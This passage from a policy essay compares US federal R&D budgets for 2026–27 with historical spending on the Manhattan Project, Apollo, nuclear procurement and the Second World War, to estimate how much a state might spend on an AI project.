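For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, President Trump requested $181.4 billion for R&D and research plant, 6 percent below the estimate for 2025. According to CRS, this included $37.1 billion that the Pentagon was to receive from a separate law, the reconciliation act of July 2025. Without that money, the request was about a quarter below the 2025 estimate. The request would have cut R&D by 41 percent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, and by 55 percent at the National Science Foundation.

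Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts. By early February 2026 it had enacted $47.5 billion for NIH, which was $19.6 billion more than the request, and $8.8 billion for the National Science Foundation, more than twice the request. NASA's appropriation fell by 2 percent and the Energy Department's research-related accounts by less than half a percent. The Pentagon's research, development, test and evaluation accounts rose by 3 percent, to $148.6 billion.

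Adding these sums and dividing by GDP would overstate federal R&D spending, mainly because the Pentagon's accounts include operational systems development, late-stage work that OMB dropped from its definition of R&D in 2016. The Pentagon's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists $143.3 billion for fiscal 2025, of which $51.4 billion was for this late-stage work. Subtracting it leaves $91.9 billion, almost exactly the Pentagon R&D figure that CRS obtained from OMB.

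The same document adds $65.5 billion of reconciliation money to the Pentagon's regular research appropriation for 2026, for a total of $210.4 billion. Excluding operational systems and a small software program leaves about $140 billion. Civilian R&D was about $100 billion in 2025, and the enacted sums suggest it changed little in 2026. The government therefore authorized roughly $240 billion of R&D for 2026. If GDP has grown by 5 percent a year since 2024, that is about 0.74 percent of GDP, up from 0.69 percent in 2024 on the same basis. The increase is almost entirely military and depends on a one-time law. Agencies will also spend the money over several years, so the share in the survey series should rise by less.

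### The 2027 request and Congress

The fiscal 2027 request, which Trump sent to Congress in April 2026, goes much further in the same direction. Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) puts it at $1.5 trillion for defense, up 42 percent, and $660 billion for all non-defense accounts, down 10 percent. The request for the Pentagon's research accounts is $343.7 billion, nearly two and a half times the 2025 amount.

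Very little of that increase is for science. The Department of War would spend $2.1 billion on basic research in 2027, down from $2.7 billion in 2025. Three quarters of the growth since 2025 would go to prototypes and operational systems. If Congress granted the whole Pentagon request and kept civilian research spending flat, federal R&D by OMB's definition would be about 0.9 percent of GDP, a share last seen in the early 1990s and half the 1964 peak.

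This is unlikely to happen in full. More than a third of the Pentagon's research request, $124.9 billion, is mandatory spending outside the regular appropriations bills. Smith (2026), in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, reported that the White House wanted $350 billion for defense through another reconciliation act, but that nobody had introduced the bill by September and many doubted it could pass. Democrats are due to take control of the House in January 2027, which leaves very little time for a party-line bill.

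The House and Senate have again departed from the president's budget request for civilian research, by different amounts. The table shows total agency budgets in billions of dollars, including work that is not R&D.

| Agency | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | House bill | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 8.75 | 3.96 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| NASA | 24.4 | 18.8 | science cut from 7.3 to 6.0 | 24.9 |
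| NIH | 47.5 | 5 below 2026 | 0.1 above 2026 | 0.5 above 2026 |

The science foundation's request and House figure come from the *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science societies. The Senate amounts for the foundation and NASA come from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. For NIH, the request and House figures come from the newsletter *Appropriations Update*, and the Senate figure comes from AIBS's *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026). The Senate committee did not publish its drafts for the science agencies until November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year, according to McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026).

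Some of the requested cuts are smaller than they look. The request for the National Institute of Standards and Technology is $854 million, less than half of the $1,847 million enacted for 2026. But about two thirds of the difference is money for projects that Congress added for a single year, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these figures, and a stopgap law was keeping agencies near their 2026 levels until December 11. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that both chambers still had to finish the 12 annual spending bills and that the most likely outcome was another stopgap, lasting until February or March. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a first procedural step toward combining a stopgap with the annual defense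 policy bill, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). For now, the 2026 appropriations are the best guide to regular research funding in 2027.

### Canceled grants and actual spending

An appropriation does not guarantee that an agency will spend the money on research. In April 2026, CRS warned that reported grant terminations, frozen funds and staff cuts could affect how agencies used their 2026 budgets. During the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, the administration reportedly used $8.0 billion of unspent Pentagon research money to pay military personnel.

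The national figures do not yet show how the canceled grants affected outlays, because the survey series ends in 2024, before the cancellations began. OMB's estimate of R&D funding for 2025 was $10.2 billion, or 5 percent, below 2024, although Congress had kept appropriations at the 2024 level. Canceled grants probably don't explain most of that gap, since the Pentagon accounts for $9.4 billion of it and NIH and the science foundation together for only $0.6 billion. CRS could not determine the cause, but it suggests, among other possibilities, that the 2024 figure included money left over from earlier years, or that agencies moved funds from research to other activities in the same accounts.

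Outlays also react slowly, because agencies pay most large grants in installments. Canceling a grant in 2025 may also reduce payments in 2026 and 2027, unless the agency gives the money to someone else. Members of Congress have grown concerned about delayed and unspent funds, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts. The Senate's draft bills would require agencies to report more on their spending plans.

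Canceled grants can end research projects, but they are likely to have only a small effect on federal R&D spending as a share of GDP. If NIH and the National Science Foundation left a tenth of their 2026 appropriations unspent, the shortfall would be about $5.6 billion, or less than 0.02 percent of GDP.

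## The case for treating a state AI effort as a research program

Since 1953, federal research spending has stayed between about 0.6 and 1.9 percent of GDP, by the science foundation's count. One way to apply this record to AI is to assume that a state effort would stay within the same range. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A training run makes the first copy of a new capability.
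2. States have paid for the first copies of important technologies through research programs.
3. All of those programs together never took much more than 2 percent of GDP, even during a world war and a space race.
4. A state AI effort should therefore stay near or below 2 percent as well.

Training an AI model looks more like designing and testing the first missile than producing the next thousand. Training produces the first copy of the model by setting the numerical weights that determine what it can do. Once a developer has the weights, another copy costs almost nothing to make, whereas an air force has to pay for every missile it buys.

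The atomic bomb and the moon landing are the main evidence that states pay for the first copy of a technology through research programs. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, make the fullest comparison between these projects and AI. They examine when a state might "sprint" toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches humans in every cognitive domain. In both historical cases, they write, a powerful state saw a technological opportunity of great strategic importance and spent about 0.4 percent of GDP on it in the peak year. That share was about $80 billion a year when they were writing.

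Scientific projects with lower stakes than the atomic bomb have cost far less. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, cost about $475 million a year to build, and the ITER fusion reactor just under $2 billion a year. Several countries shared the cost of each. Levin and Maas conclude that AGI could plausibly attract funding on the scale of the atomic bomb project if policymakers understood its implications.

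Their account of when money speeds up research also suggests that research budgets stay small because governments have little reason to spend more than their researchers can use. If the United States had spent 4 or even 40 percent of GDP on nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody had yet divided the problem into parts, such as enrichment and metallurgy, that separate teams could work on at once.

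This explanation for small research budgets may not hold for AI. Levin and Maas themselves consider the possibility that developers could reach AGI mainly by adding computation and data to existing methods. A state could then usefully spend much more than the physicists of 1932 could have. Forecasters who convert a share of GDP into training compute already assume something similar, so the explanation is weakest in the case they care about most.

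### One program and all federal research

The 2 percent figure covers all federal research and development in 1964, including missiles, reactors, moon rockets and medical grants. The largest single programs took only 0.4 to 0.8 percent of GDP.

Even the figure for Apollo alone varies, mostly because people count the program's spending differently. *Bubbles in Society* (2008), a study of the program, puts NASA's 1966 budget at $4.51 billion and Apollo's part of it at $2.97 billion, or about two thirds. GDP was $815 billion, so NASA's budget was 0.55 percent of GDP and Apollo's was just under 0.4 percent. The science foundation's figure for NASA is $5.93 billion, or 0.73 percent of GDP, which is close to the 0.8 percent that Epoch AI uses. It probably includes construction and staff costs that the smaller budget figure leaves out. If Apollo also accounted for two thirds of those costs, its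 share of GDP was about 0.5 percent, below the rough ceiling of 0.6 percent calculated earlier.

| Basis for the bound | Share of GDP | Annual amount in the 2023 economy |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $110 billion |
| Apollo alone, 1966 | 0.4–0.5% | $100–140 billion |
| All of NASA, 1966 | 0.7–0.8% | $200–220 billion |
| 1964 peak, minus federal research at its 2024 share | 1.2% | $340 billion |
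| All federal research, 1964 | 1.9–2.2% | $516–610 billion |

Total federal research spending is a generous upper bound for a single project. At its height, Apollo took between a fifth and just over a quarter of it. If research spending returned to its 1964 share of 1.9 percent of GDP and one AI project took all of it, the government would have to end its medical research, weapons development and all other research. If those activities kept their 2024 share of 0.63 percent, the AI project could receive about 1.2 percent. The government could also add a project costing 1.9 percent to its existing research, but the total would then be about 2.5 percent of GDP, more than in any year on record.

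One project can still quickly crowd out others within an agency. Apollo received 17 percent of NASA's budget in 1963 and two thirds in 1966. An AI project could crowd out other research at the Energy Department, for example, but the department's entire research funding was only 0.07 percent of GDP in 2024.

### Limits, forecasts and yardsticks

The best-known cap on AI spending comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was estimating when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model, one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. For this estimate, Cotra guessed that nobody would spend more than 1 percent of the largest country's GDP on a single training run.

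Cotra takes the Manhattan Project and Apollo to show that a government could spend around 0.75 percent of GDP for about four years. Transformative AI would probably be worth more than either, both economically and strategically, so Cotra raises this to 1 percent for five years, or 5 percent of one year's GDP in total. Because developers also have to pay for staff and earlier experiments, Cotra assumes that the whole project costs five times as much as the final training run. That leaves 1 percent of a year's GDP for the run itself.

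The cap is therefore less strict than it sounds, since it allows a project more than five times as large as the Manhattan Project, which cost about 0.9 percent of one year's GDP in total. Cotra considered using a share of world output but chose national GDP because it offered more historical reference points.

In Cotra's model, the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and the cost doubles every two years. At that rate, spending would reach the cap in the early 2040s. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050, so the cap affects the later part of the forecast, when affordable computation grows only as fast as chips get cheaper and the economy grows.

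Two years earlier, Carey (2018) had used the same percentage in *Interpreting AI compute trends* to estimate how long anyone could afford the growth in AI computation. OpenAI had found that the computation used in the largest AI experiments was doubling every 3.5 months. The most expensive experiment so far, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, had probably cost about $10 million. Carey assumed that the US government could spend at most 1 percent of GDP, or $200 billion, on one experiment. Costs were growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, so the trend would reach that limit in five or six years.

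Carey took his cap of 1 percent of GDP from the Manhattan Project, but his source gives that figure for the project's cost over three years, and spending in the peak year was 0.4 percent. The mistake hardly affects his result, because a cap of 0.5 percent would have ended the trend only four or five months sooner. Even a wartime share of 40 percent would have extended it by only about two years.

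The choice of cap matters much more when spending grows slowly. At Cotra's rate of one doubling every two years, raising the cap from 1 to 40 percent of GDP would let spending grow for over a decade longer. Growth in training compute slowed to about fourfold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. Nobody had come close to a $200 billion experiment by 2024, so Carey's cap has not been tested.

Other writers use the same historical shares without claiming that they set a limit. Epoch AI includes spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo in its definition of a national AI project, and says it is not predicting one. Its result shows how much computation that money could buy, but because the spending is assumed, the result isn't evidence that a government would spend it.

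Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the two programs "salient historical analogies" and put each at about half a percent of GDP in its peak years. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to the most advanced AI development. They think the US government will probably pursue a national project, which they consider too dangerous, but they don't forecast its budget.

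| Source | Share of GDP | What the share measures | How the source uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 1% | One final training run | A limit within a forecast |
| Carey | 1% | One AI experiment | A limit |
| Levin and Maas | 0.4% | Peak annual spending | A tentative forecast |
| Epoch AI | 0.4–0.8% | Peak annual spending | A scale |
| Barnett and Scher | About 0.5% | Peak annual spending | An analogy |

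All five start from single programs, and none uses total federal research spending. A bound of 2 percent is therefore a weaker claim than any of the five, and easier to defend.

### Research spending during total war

The best evidence for the argument comes from the Second World War. Tunguz puts war spending in 1944 at 37.8 percent of GDP. Military research was 0.59 percent of GDP, or less than two cents of every dollar spent on the war. Research was a smaller share of GDP in 1943 and almost the same share in 1945. Even with the Manhattan Project's full 0.4 percent added to the 1944 figure, which may count some of the money twice, research comes to only about 1 percent of GDP.

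These numbers make it hard to infer the size of a research budget directly from the stakes of a conflict. The government believed the war threatened the country's survival, spent more than a third of national output on it, and knew that radar and the bomb might affect the outcome. It still spent nearly all of the money on soldiers, ships, aircraft and ammunition. Anyone who expects a state to spend 10 or 20 percent of GDP on AI because the stakes would be as high as in 1944 has to explain why this research program would take a so much larger share than the wartime ones did.

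Gross and Sampat's history of the wartime research office suggests that spending may have been low because the office was shorter of people than of money. More money could not have trained many more physicists by 1945. Vannevar Bush also required every project to help win the current war, which led him to favor the atomic bomb over advanced rockets because it had a better chance of being ready in time. An AI project would also need scarce experts, but it could spend most of its money on chips, so the wartime share may be too low to use as a guide.

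Little of the bomb's cost was research in the narrow sense. The office's accounts show that it authorized $18.1 million for work on atomic fission up to September 1943, less than 1 percent of the roughly $2 billion the bomb eventually cost. Much of the rest went into factories. It is reasonable to count those factories in the cost of the first copy, because the country needed them to make even one bomb. But the bound should then include industrial spending that research statistics often leave out.

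Penicillin is a similar case. The drug already existed, and the main problem was making enough of it. The research office arranged clinical tests and shared information, while companies paid for their own early production work and other agencies helped them build larger plants. Monthly output rose from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. Little of the cost of that expansion would appear in the research office's budget.

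### Two cases and an observed maximum

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are only two cases, and people remember them partly because they were so large. Levin and Maas acknowledge their "limited sample of historical precedents". Their paper also mentions a much closer precedent for a state AI effort, the Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran it from 1983 to 1993 to pursue something like what people now call AGI, and spent about $100 million a year on it, or roughly 0.002 percent of GDP.

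Choosing the two largest programs is a sensible way to set an upper bound, but it biases estimates of a government's likely spending upwards, since most research programs never come close to 0.4 percent of GDP.

Two cases are also too few to establish a limit. If there were no reason to expect a state AI project to be larger or smaller than the Manhattan Project or Apollo, it would have a one-in-three chance of being the largest of the three. Adding the six smaller research projects that Levin and Maas discuss, including the Strategic Computing Initiative, lowers that chance to one in nine. The calculation is crude, but it shows how much the answer depends on which cases a forecaster includes.

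The most that governments have spent on one kind of project reflects the circumstances at the time, and they might spend more under different ones. *Organizing and financing interstellar space projects* (2011) puts Apollo at 0.4 percent of GDP, notes that no later space program has matched this, and suggests that it might be the most governments are willing to spend on space. But it adds that a global effort with the same sense of urgency could raise several hundred billion dollars a year.

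Federal research spending has risen far above past levels before. In 1940 it was perhaps 0.1 percent of GDP. Military research alone reached about six times that share by 1944, and all federal research reached nearly 19 times that share by 1964. The 1964 record has lasted much longer, standing for sixty years through the last 25 years of the Cold War and several changes in what the government wanted from research. That is better evidence of a ceiling than two programs are, though the government did not try to build anything like AGI on a large scale in that time.

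### The wartime model and the Apollo model

Gross and Sampat warn more generally against using wartime research as a template. Politicians usually invoke the Manhattan Project, but Gross and Sampat think it can give a distorted picture because the research office ran dozens of other programs at the same time. They also agree with David Mowery and two colleagues that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had an unusually simple structure, each with one technical goal and one customer, the government. Research on climate change, by contrast, has to serve many users, and private companies will have to put much of it into practice.

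A state AI effort would fall between these cases. A single large training run has a fairly clear technical goal, but companies, hospitals and armies would all want to use the result. The government paid the whole cost of the bomb, but it would not have to do so for AI if private customers were willing to pay for the result.

Gross and Sampat write about how to organize research, so their warnings don't directly show that the historical shares are too high or too low. But some of their observations bear on how much to spend. The wartime office could draw on hundreds of companies and dozens of universities. The United States now has thousands of companies and nearly 300 universities that do research, so a modern government could put more money to use at once. Gross and Sampat also note that a crisis makes it easier to raise money and build coalitions, partly because everyone expects the effort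 to end. Without a crisis, a forecaster should therefore expect less than the Manhattan Project's share.

Other writers accept the research comparison but disagree about which program to copy. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025) argue in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that Apollo would be a better model. Apollo was a public, civilian program that produced technology with many uses, while the Manhattan Project was secret, military and devoted to a single weapon. Chessen and Martell think a secret AGI project would lose public trust and encourage a military race with China.

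The choice barely affects total spending, since Chessen and Martell put both programs at about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, or $100 billion today. But it could greatly affect how much is left for training compute, because their version of Apollo would also pay for AI education, help for small businesses, safety research, a national data system and new power plants. A forecaster who assumed that all $100 billion would go to chips would overestimate the size of the training run.

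These comparisons all assume that the state can stop paying once it has a first copy. The United States kept spending after the first atomic bomb. In a footnote, Carey puts later spending on nuclear weapons at 4.5 percent of GDP for several years, more than ten times the Manhattan Project's peak share. That figure is probably too high for the late 1940s, because it was calculated by multiplying the weapons' average share of defense spending from 1947 to 1952 by the unusually large defense budget of 1952, during the Korean War. But a state competing with a rival might likewise want a larger AI model every year and enough chips to run millions of copies of each one.

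## The case for weapons procurement or total war as the comparison

People who find the research comparison too low usually have weapons procurement or total war in mind, which give very different bounds on state spending on AI. The whole US nuclear force cost very roughly 3 percent of GDP a year in the late 1950s, while the Second World War took about 38 percent in 1944.

### Buying chips in quantity

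A state that wanted AI for military use could keep buying chips after its first model worked, both to train larger models and to run more copies. If a government has a model that finds security flaws in software, twice as many chips let it search twice as much code in a day, much as twice as many bombers let an air force attack twice as many targets. The budget then depends more on how much capacity the state wants than on the cost of developing the first model.

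Nuclear weapons followed this pattern. *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (Schwartz 1998) presents the results of a four-year Brookings Institution study. The stockpile grew from about 1,400 bombs in 1953 to more than 24,000 in 1961. In 1953 alone, the government committed almost as much money to bomb materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium as it had spent on the entire Manhattan Project. The Atomic Energy Commission's capital investment rose from $1.4 billion in 1947 to almost $9 billion in 1955, according to Richard Rhodes's history *Dark Sun*, as quoted in a reader's notes titled *Making of the Atomic Bomb; Dark Sun*. By 1957 the commission was using 6.7 percent of the country's electricity.

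Delivery systems were expensive too. The B-29 bomber cost more than the Manhattan Project, according to former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in *The Project* (2024), from the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Schwiebert, an Air Force historian, put the cost of the service's ballistic missiles at about $17 billion over ten years. By 1958, the program was spending more than $1 billion a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Force's Ballistic Missile Program*.

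| Program | Period | Share of GDP per year | Same share of the 2023 economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 bomber | 1943–45 | More than 0.3% | More than $80 billion |
| Air Force ballistic missiles | 1954–64 | About 0.3% | About $90 billion |
| Atomic Energy Commission plant | 1947–55 | About 0.3% | About $80 billion |
| Bomb materials | 1953 | About 0.5% | About $140 billion |
| All nuclear weapons programs | Late 1950s | Roughly 3% | Roughly $800 billion |

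These shares are approximate. The B-29 row uses the Manhattan Project's $2 billion, spread over three years, as a minimum. The share for bomb materials would be higher if Schwartz adjusted that comparison for inflation, as he did with the study's totals. The missile figure includes development, so it overlaps with the research spending described earlier.

The last row combines two figures. Schwartz's study estimates that nuclear weapons cost nearly $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars from 1940 to 1996, about 29 percent of all military spending, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Nuclear Reckoning*. National defense took 10.1 percent of GDP in fiscal 1957, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Historical Tables*, so a 29 percent share would be about 3 percent of GDP. The true figure may have been higher, because Schwartz attributes only 15 percent of the cost of general-purpose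 forces to nuclear weapons but suspects that the share approached 50 percent in the 1950s and 1960s. Carey's 4.5 percent looks too high for the late 1940s but is more believable for the 1950s.

No single program in the table clearly took a larger share of GDP than NASA did in 1966. Even if the B-29 had cost twice as much as the Manhattan Project, it would have averaged only about 0.6 percent of GDP over those three years. Procurement gives a much higher bound than research only if AI resembles a whole arsenal. Aschenbrenner thinks it does. He expects superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) to make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, so the military would have to replace it.

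But most of the money for an arsenal doesn't go into the central invention. Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* puts the nuclear total at $5.8 trillion, including future cleanup and dismantling. Only 7 percent of that, or $409 billion, paid for developing, testing and building the bombs, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Schwartz finds that 86 percent of the spending went to delivering the weapons, controlling them and defending against them. If a program cost 3 percent of GDP and 7 percent of its budget went to training compute, that compute would receive about 0.2 percent of GDP, half of the Manhattan Project's peak share.

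That estimate is probably too low for AI. A bomber cannot be turned into a bomb, but many of the chips that run today's model can also help train the next one. A state with a large stock of chips for military use could divert much of it to a single training run for a few months.

Nuclear procurement also went well past what senior officers thought necessary. In 1957 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, believed that the equivalent of 720 warheads on submarines would deter the Soviet Union. The United States had almost six times as many deployed. Schwartz blames part of the excess on rivalry between the services and on secrecy in choosing targets. By 1964 the country had so much enriched uranium that it stopped making more. But chips lose value faster than uranium. Epoch AI writes off their cost over four years, so a state that wanted a large stock of modern chips would have to keep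 buying new ones.

### AI as a matter of survival

State spending on AI would resemble spending in a total war if leaders believed that the first country with superintelligence could disarm all the others. They would then have no reason to stop at the cost of Apollo or even of the nuclear arsenal, and would spend whatever the economy could bear, as in 1944. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says superintelligence could give whoever controls it "an unmatched strategic advantage", and argues that the stakes are too high to leave private laboratories as exposed to Chinese espionage as they are.

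Aschenbrenner goes furthest in putting dollar figures on these stakes. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, another essay in the series, he calls the peak shares of GDP spent on the Manhattan Project and Apollo "surprisingly small". He projects total AI investment of $1 trillion a year by 2027, or about 3 percent of GDP. By about 2030, he expects a single training cluster, a group of data-center chips working together, to cost more than $1 trillion and use electricity equal to over 20 percent of current US production. He thinks a cluster costing about $100 billion will probably be enough for AGI, and that the larger one might be enough for superintelligence.

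Aschenbrenner expects companies to pay for most of this at first. He predicts a government project by 2027 or 2028, for which Congress "will appropriate trillions for chips and power". For comparison, Congress authorized roughly $240 billion for all federal R&D in 2026.

He offers two precedents for public spending on that scale. During the Second World War, the United States borrowed over 60 percent of its GDP, and Britain and Japan borrowed over 100 percent. In the spring of 2020, Congress appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP within weeks of recognizing the danger of Covid.

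Both percentages overstate what a government could spend on AI each year. The wartime borrowing equaled 60 percent of GDP over four years, or about 15 percent a year. Much of the Covid money went to households and businesses as checks, loans and benefits, which didn't require anyone to build anything. That spending is good evidence that Congress can act quickly when frightened, but weaker evidence that the government could buy that much new equipment.

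Aschenbrenner's figures are also far below a wartime share. If the government paid $1 trillion a year, that would be about 3.6 percent of 2023 GDP. Spending on the nuclear arsenal is a close enough precedent for that, so his argument doesn't need the comparison with wartime spending in 1944.

### Davidson's higher cap

Tom Davidson, who worked with Cotra at Open Philanthropy, also allows much more spending than Cotra does, but for economic reasons. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) models how quickly AI could go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. In Cotra's forecast, spending on the largest training run grows by only 3 percent a year after it reaches about $200 billion. Davidson lets it double about every three years until it reaches 1 percent of world GDP, or about $1 trillion. Going from $200 billion to $1 trillion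 takes about seven years at Davidson's rate and more than fifty at Cotra's.

The longer *Takeoff speeds report* derives the cap in two steps:

1. About 60 percent of GDP goes to wages. If AI did the work that human brains do now, the world might pay a similar share to rent chips. Davidson lowers this to 10 percent, to allow for the other costs of running AI and the possibility that AI work is cheaper than human work.
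2. At most about a tenth of the world's computing could go into one training run, for example 30 percent of all chips for four months. A tenth of 10 percent is 1 percent.

The longer document is inconsistent about this limit. It sets the limit at 10 percent of world output, but the text right after that reads "Why 30%?", and a footnote uses 30 percent to calculate a cap of 3 percent of world output for the largest run. The same footnote converts Cotra's cap to 0.25 percent. Davidson's cap is therefore four times as high as Cotra's if the limit is 10 percent and twelve times as high if it is 30 percent. The summary uses 10 percent.

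Davidson justifies the difference by arguing that AI would already be producing tens of trillions of dollars a year by the time of such a training run. The money could come from companies or governments anywhere, so his cap is not a forecast of what one state would spend. If the United States paid for the whole run, it would need about 3.6 percent of its GDP. In his simulations, AGI usually arrives before spending gets that high.

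Davidson uses wartime evidence to estimate how fast chip production could grow. Munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew at between 20 and 45 percent a year, and at up to 80 percent in the United States, which started from a low base. Davidson expects chip production to grow more slowly, at about 22 percent a year, because governments could refit existing factories to make munitions but cannot do the same for advanced chips. He estimates that chip research would grow at about 17 percent a year, based partly on federal defense R&D, which grew at 15 percent a year from 1950 to 1962. A forecaster can therefore use weapons procurement to estimate growth in chip production and federal research spending to estimate growth in chip design.

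### Attacks and alarms

The main objection to the total-war comparison is that the United States spent 38 percent of GDP on defense only after Japan had attacked it. The table shows defense outlays by fiscal year, from the Historical Tables, and military investment by calendar year, which covers weapons, bases and other long-lived assets. The investment figures are the official series in DBnomics' *National defense (line 3)* minus the military research spending given earlier.

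| Year | Defense outlays, share of GDP | Investment in weapons and bases, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 1941 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 1942 | 17.8% | 15.7% |
| 1943 | 37.1% | 18.4% |
| 1944 | 37.9% | 15.8% |
| 1945 | 37.5% | 9.9% |
| 1947 | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| 1950 | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| 1953 | 14.2% | 3.8% |

Estimates of the peak vary slightly. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* puts defense spending above 40 percent of GDP in 1943 and 1944. No other American war came close. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* (2010), the First World War cost 13.6 percent of GDP in its most expensive year, and the Civil War cost the Union 11.3 percent. A forecaster who uses 1944 as the comparison is therefore choosing the peak year of the war that cost the most relative to GDP.

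Sputnik is probably a better precedent for a rival's sudden breakthrough in AI, since it was a technological shock in which nobody died. Missile funding "vastly increased" afterwards, according to a U.S. Space Force history, but total defense outlays hardly moved. They rose 6 percent in three years, from $45.4 billion in fiscal 1957 to $48.1 billion in fiscal 1960, which was slower than the growth of the economy. The Pentagon paid for missiles largely by moving money within its budget. The Korean War, by contrast, nearly quadrupled defense outlays between fiscal 1950 and 1953.

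However, US defense spending rose sharply before the country was attacked. It went from 1.7 percent of GDP in fiscal 1940 to 5.6 percent in fiscal 1941, which ended more than five months before Pearl Harbor. France had fallen, and fear of what might follow was enough to prompt the increase. The same rise of about 4 percentage points would be roughly $1.1 trillion a year in the 2023 economy, close to what Aschenbrenner has in mind. Fear without an attack has therefore produced spending well above that of any research program, though far below the 1944 level. In 1957 defense already took 10 percent of GDP, which may be why Sputnik added so little.

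Politicians also compare projects to wars and moon landings much more often than they fund them on that scale. In CSIS's *Moonshots Are Expensive*, James Lewis calls the moonshot "invoked but not copied", since no later proposal had funding near Apollo's. He puts the cost of the wars that followed the September 2001 attacks at up to $8 trillion over 22 fiscal years, or about 2 percent of GDP a year. Even that spending, a response to a real attack, was close to federal research's share of GDP in 1964.

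Wartime spending also ended quickly. Defense spending stayed above 30 percent of GDP for only three fiscal years and was down to 3.5 percent by fiscal 1948. This only partly weakens the comparison, because three years might be enough to build a very large cluster and train a model on it. A state that wanted to keep replacing its chips after that would need something more like the Cold War defense budget.

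A more serious difficulty with the total-war comparison is that investment in weapons and bases made up less than half of defense spending in 1944. Much of the rest went to pay, supplies and operations, and an AI project would not have to support an army of millions. Military investment peaked at 18 percent of GDP in 1943, which is a better wartime bound for buying equipment than 38 percent. Even that 18 percent covered every ship, tank and aircraft the country was building.

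A war could also make chips harder to get. Epoch AI notes that a national AI project might begin during a conflict over Taiwan, when the government would be more willing to pay for hardware but Nvidia would be less likely to be able to supply it. The government would also be borrowing from a worse starting position. The Next Web reported that federal debt passed 100 percent of GDP in 2026, so repeating the wartime borrowing would take it to about 160 percent.

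### Proof before the largest purchases

Governments usually buy weapons in quantity after seeing them work. The Air Force deployed its Thor and Atlas missiles in large numbers only after successful launches in late 1957, and it had 132 Atlas launchers in service by the end of 1962. On this view, procurement is a poor comparison for a training run whose result nobody has yet seen.

The B-29 is an exception, and it shows that a government can be frightened enough to buy a weapon before it has proof that the weapon works. The Army Air Forces ordered the bomber into quantity production months before its first flight in September 1942, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Development of the Boeing B-29*, which calls this "a bold wartime gamble".

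A government might not have to gamble as much on AI as on the atomic bomb, because each AI model gives some evidence about the next. Officials considering a trillion-dollar cluster could look at what a $100 billion cluster had produced, whereas officials in 1942 could not test a small atomic bomb before paying for the factories. Aschenbrenner expects the government to act after alarming demonstrations, such as a model that hacks critical systems by itself or helps novices make biological weapons. Davidson also models AI as having enormous economic value before the largest training runs. This early evidence seems the best reason to think that a state might spend more on AI than it did on the bomb. Some risk would remain, because a model trained with ten times the compute might disappoint, whereas the thousandth B-29 performed much like the first.

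AI's military value also doesn't determine who pays for it. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts Aschenbrenner's premises that spending will grow a hundredfold, that this will be enough for AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military competition. It disputes that the government will therefore take over the research and the data centers. In reply, a LessWrong commenter defends the nuclear analogy, arguing that AI depends on huge training clusters that a government can monitor, much as the bomb depended on enriching uranium. The commenter says electricity, aerospace and the Internet had no such choke point.

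Aerospace is still a useful case for estimating a budget. Aircraft were vital to national defense, yet private companies built them and the government was one customer among several. If AI developed the same way, the state would pay for the models and computing time it used, and private investors would pay for most of the clusters.

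## The case that private investment has overtaken the historical comparison

Private investors already pay for most AI data centers, and they now spend a larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project or Apollo did. In *16 charts that explain the AI boom*, Williams (2025) found that five technology companies spent $97 billion on capital expenditure in the second quarter of 2025, or 1.28 percent of US GDP for that quarter. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP and NASA at about 0.8 percent.

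This comparison supports a third position on state spending. If companies alone spend more on AI than the historical shares of GDP, those shares cannot cap total AI spending, though they may still cap what a government would add from its own budget.

### What the investment figures count

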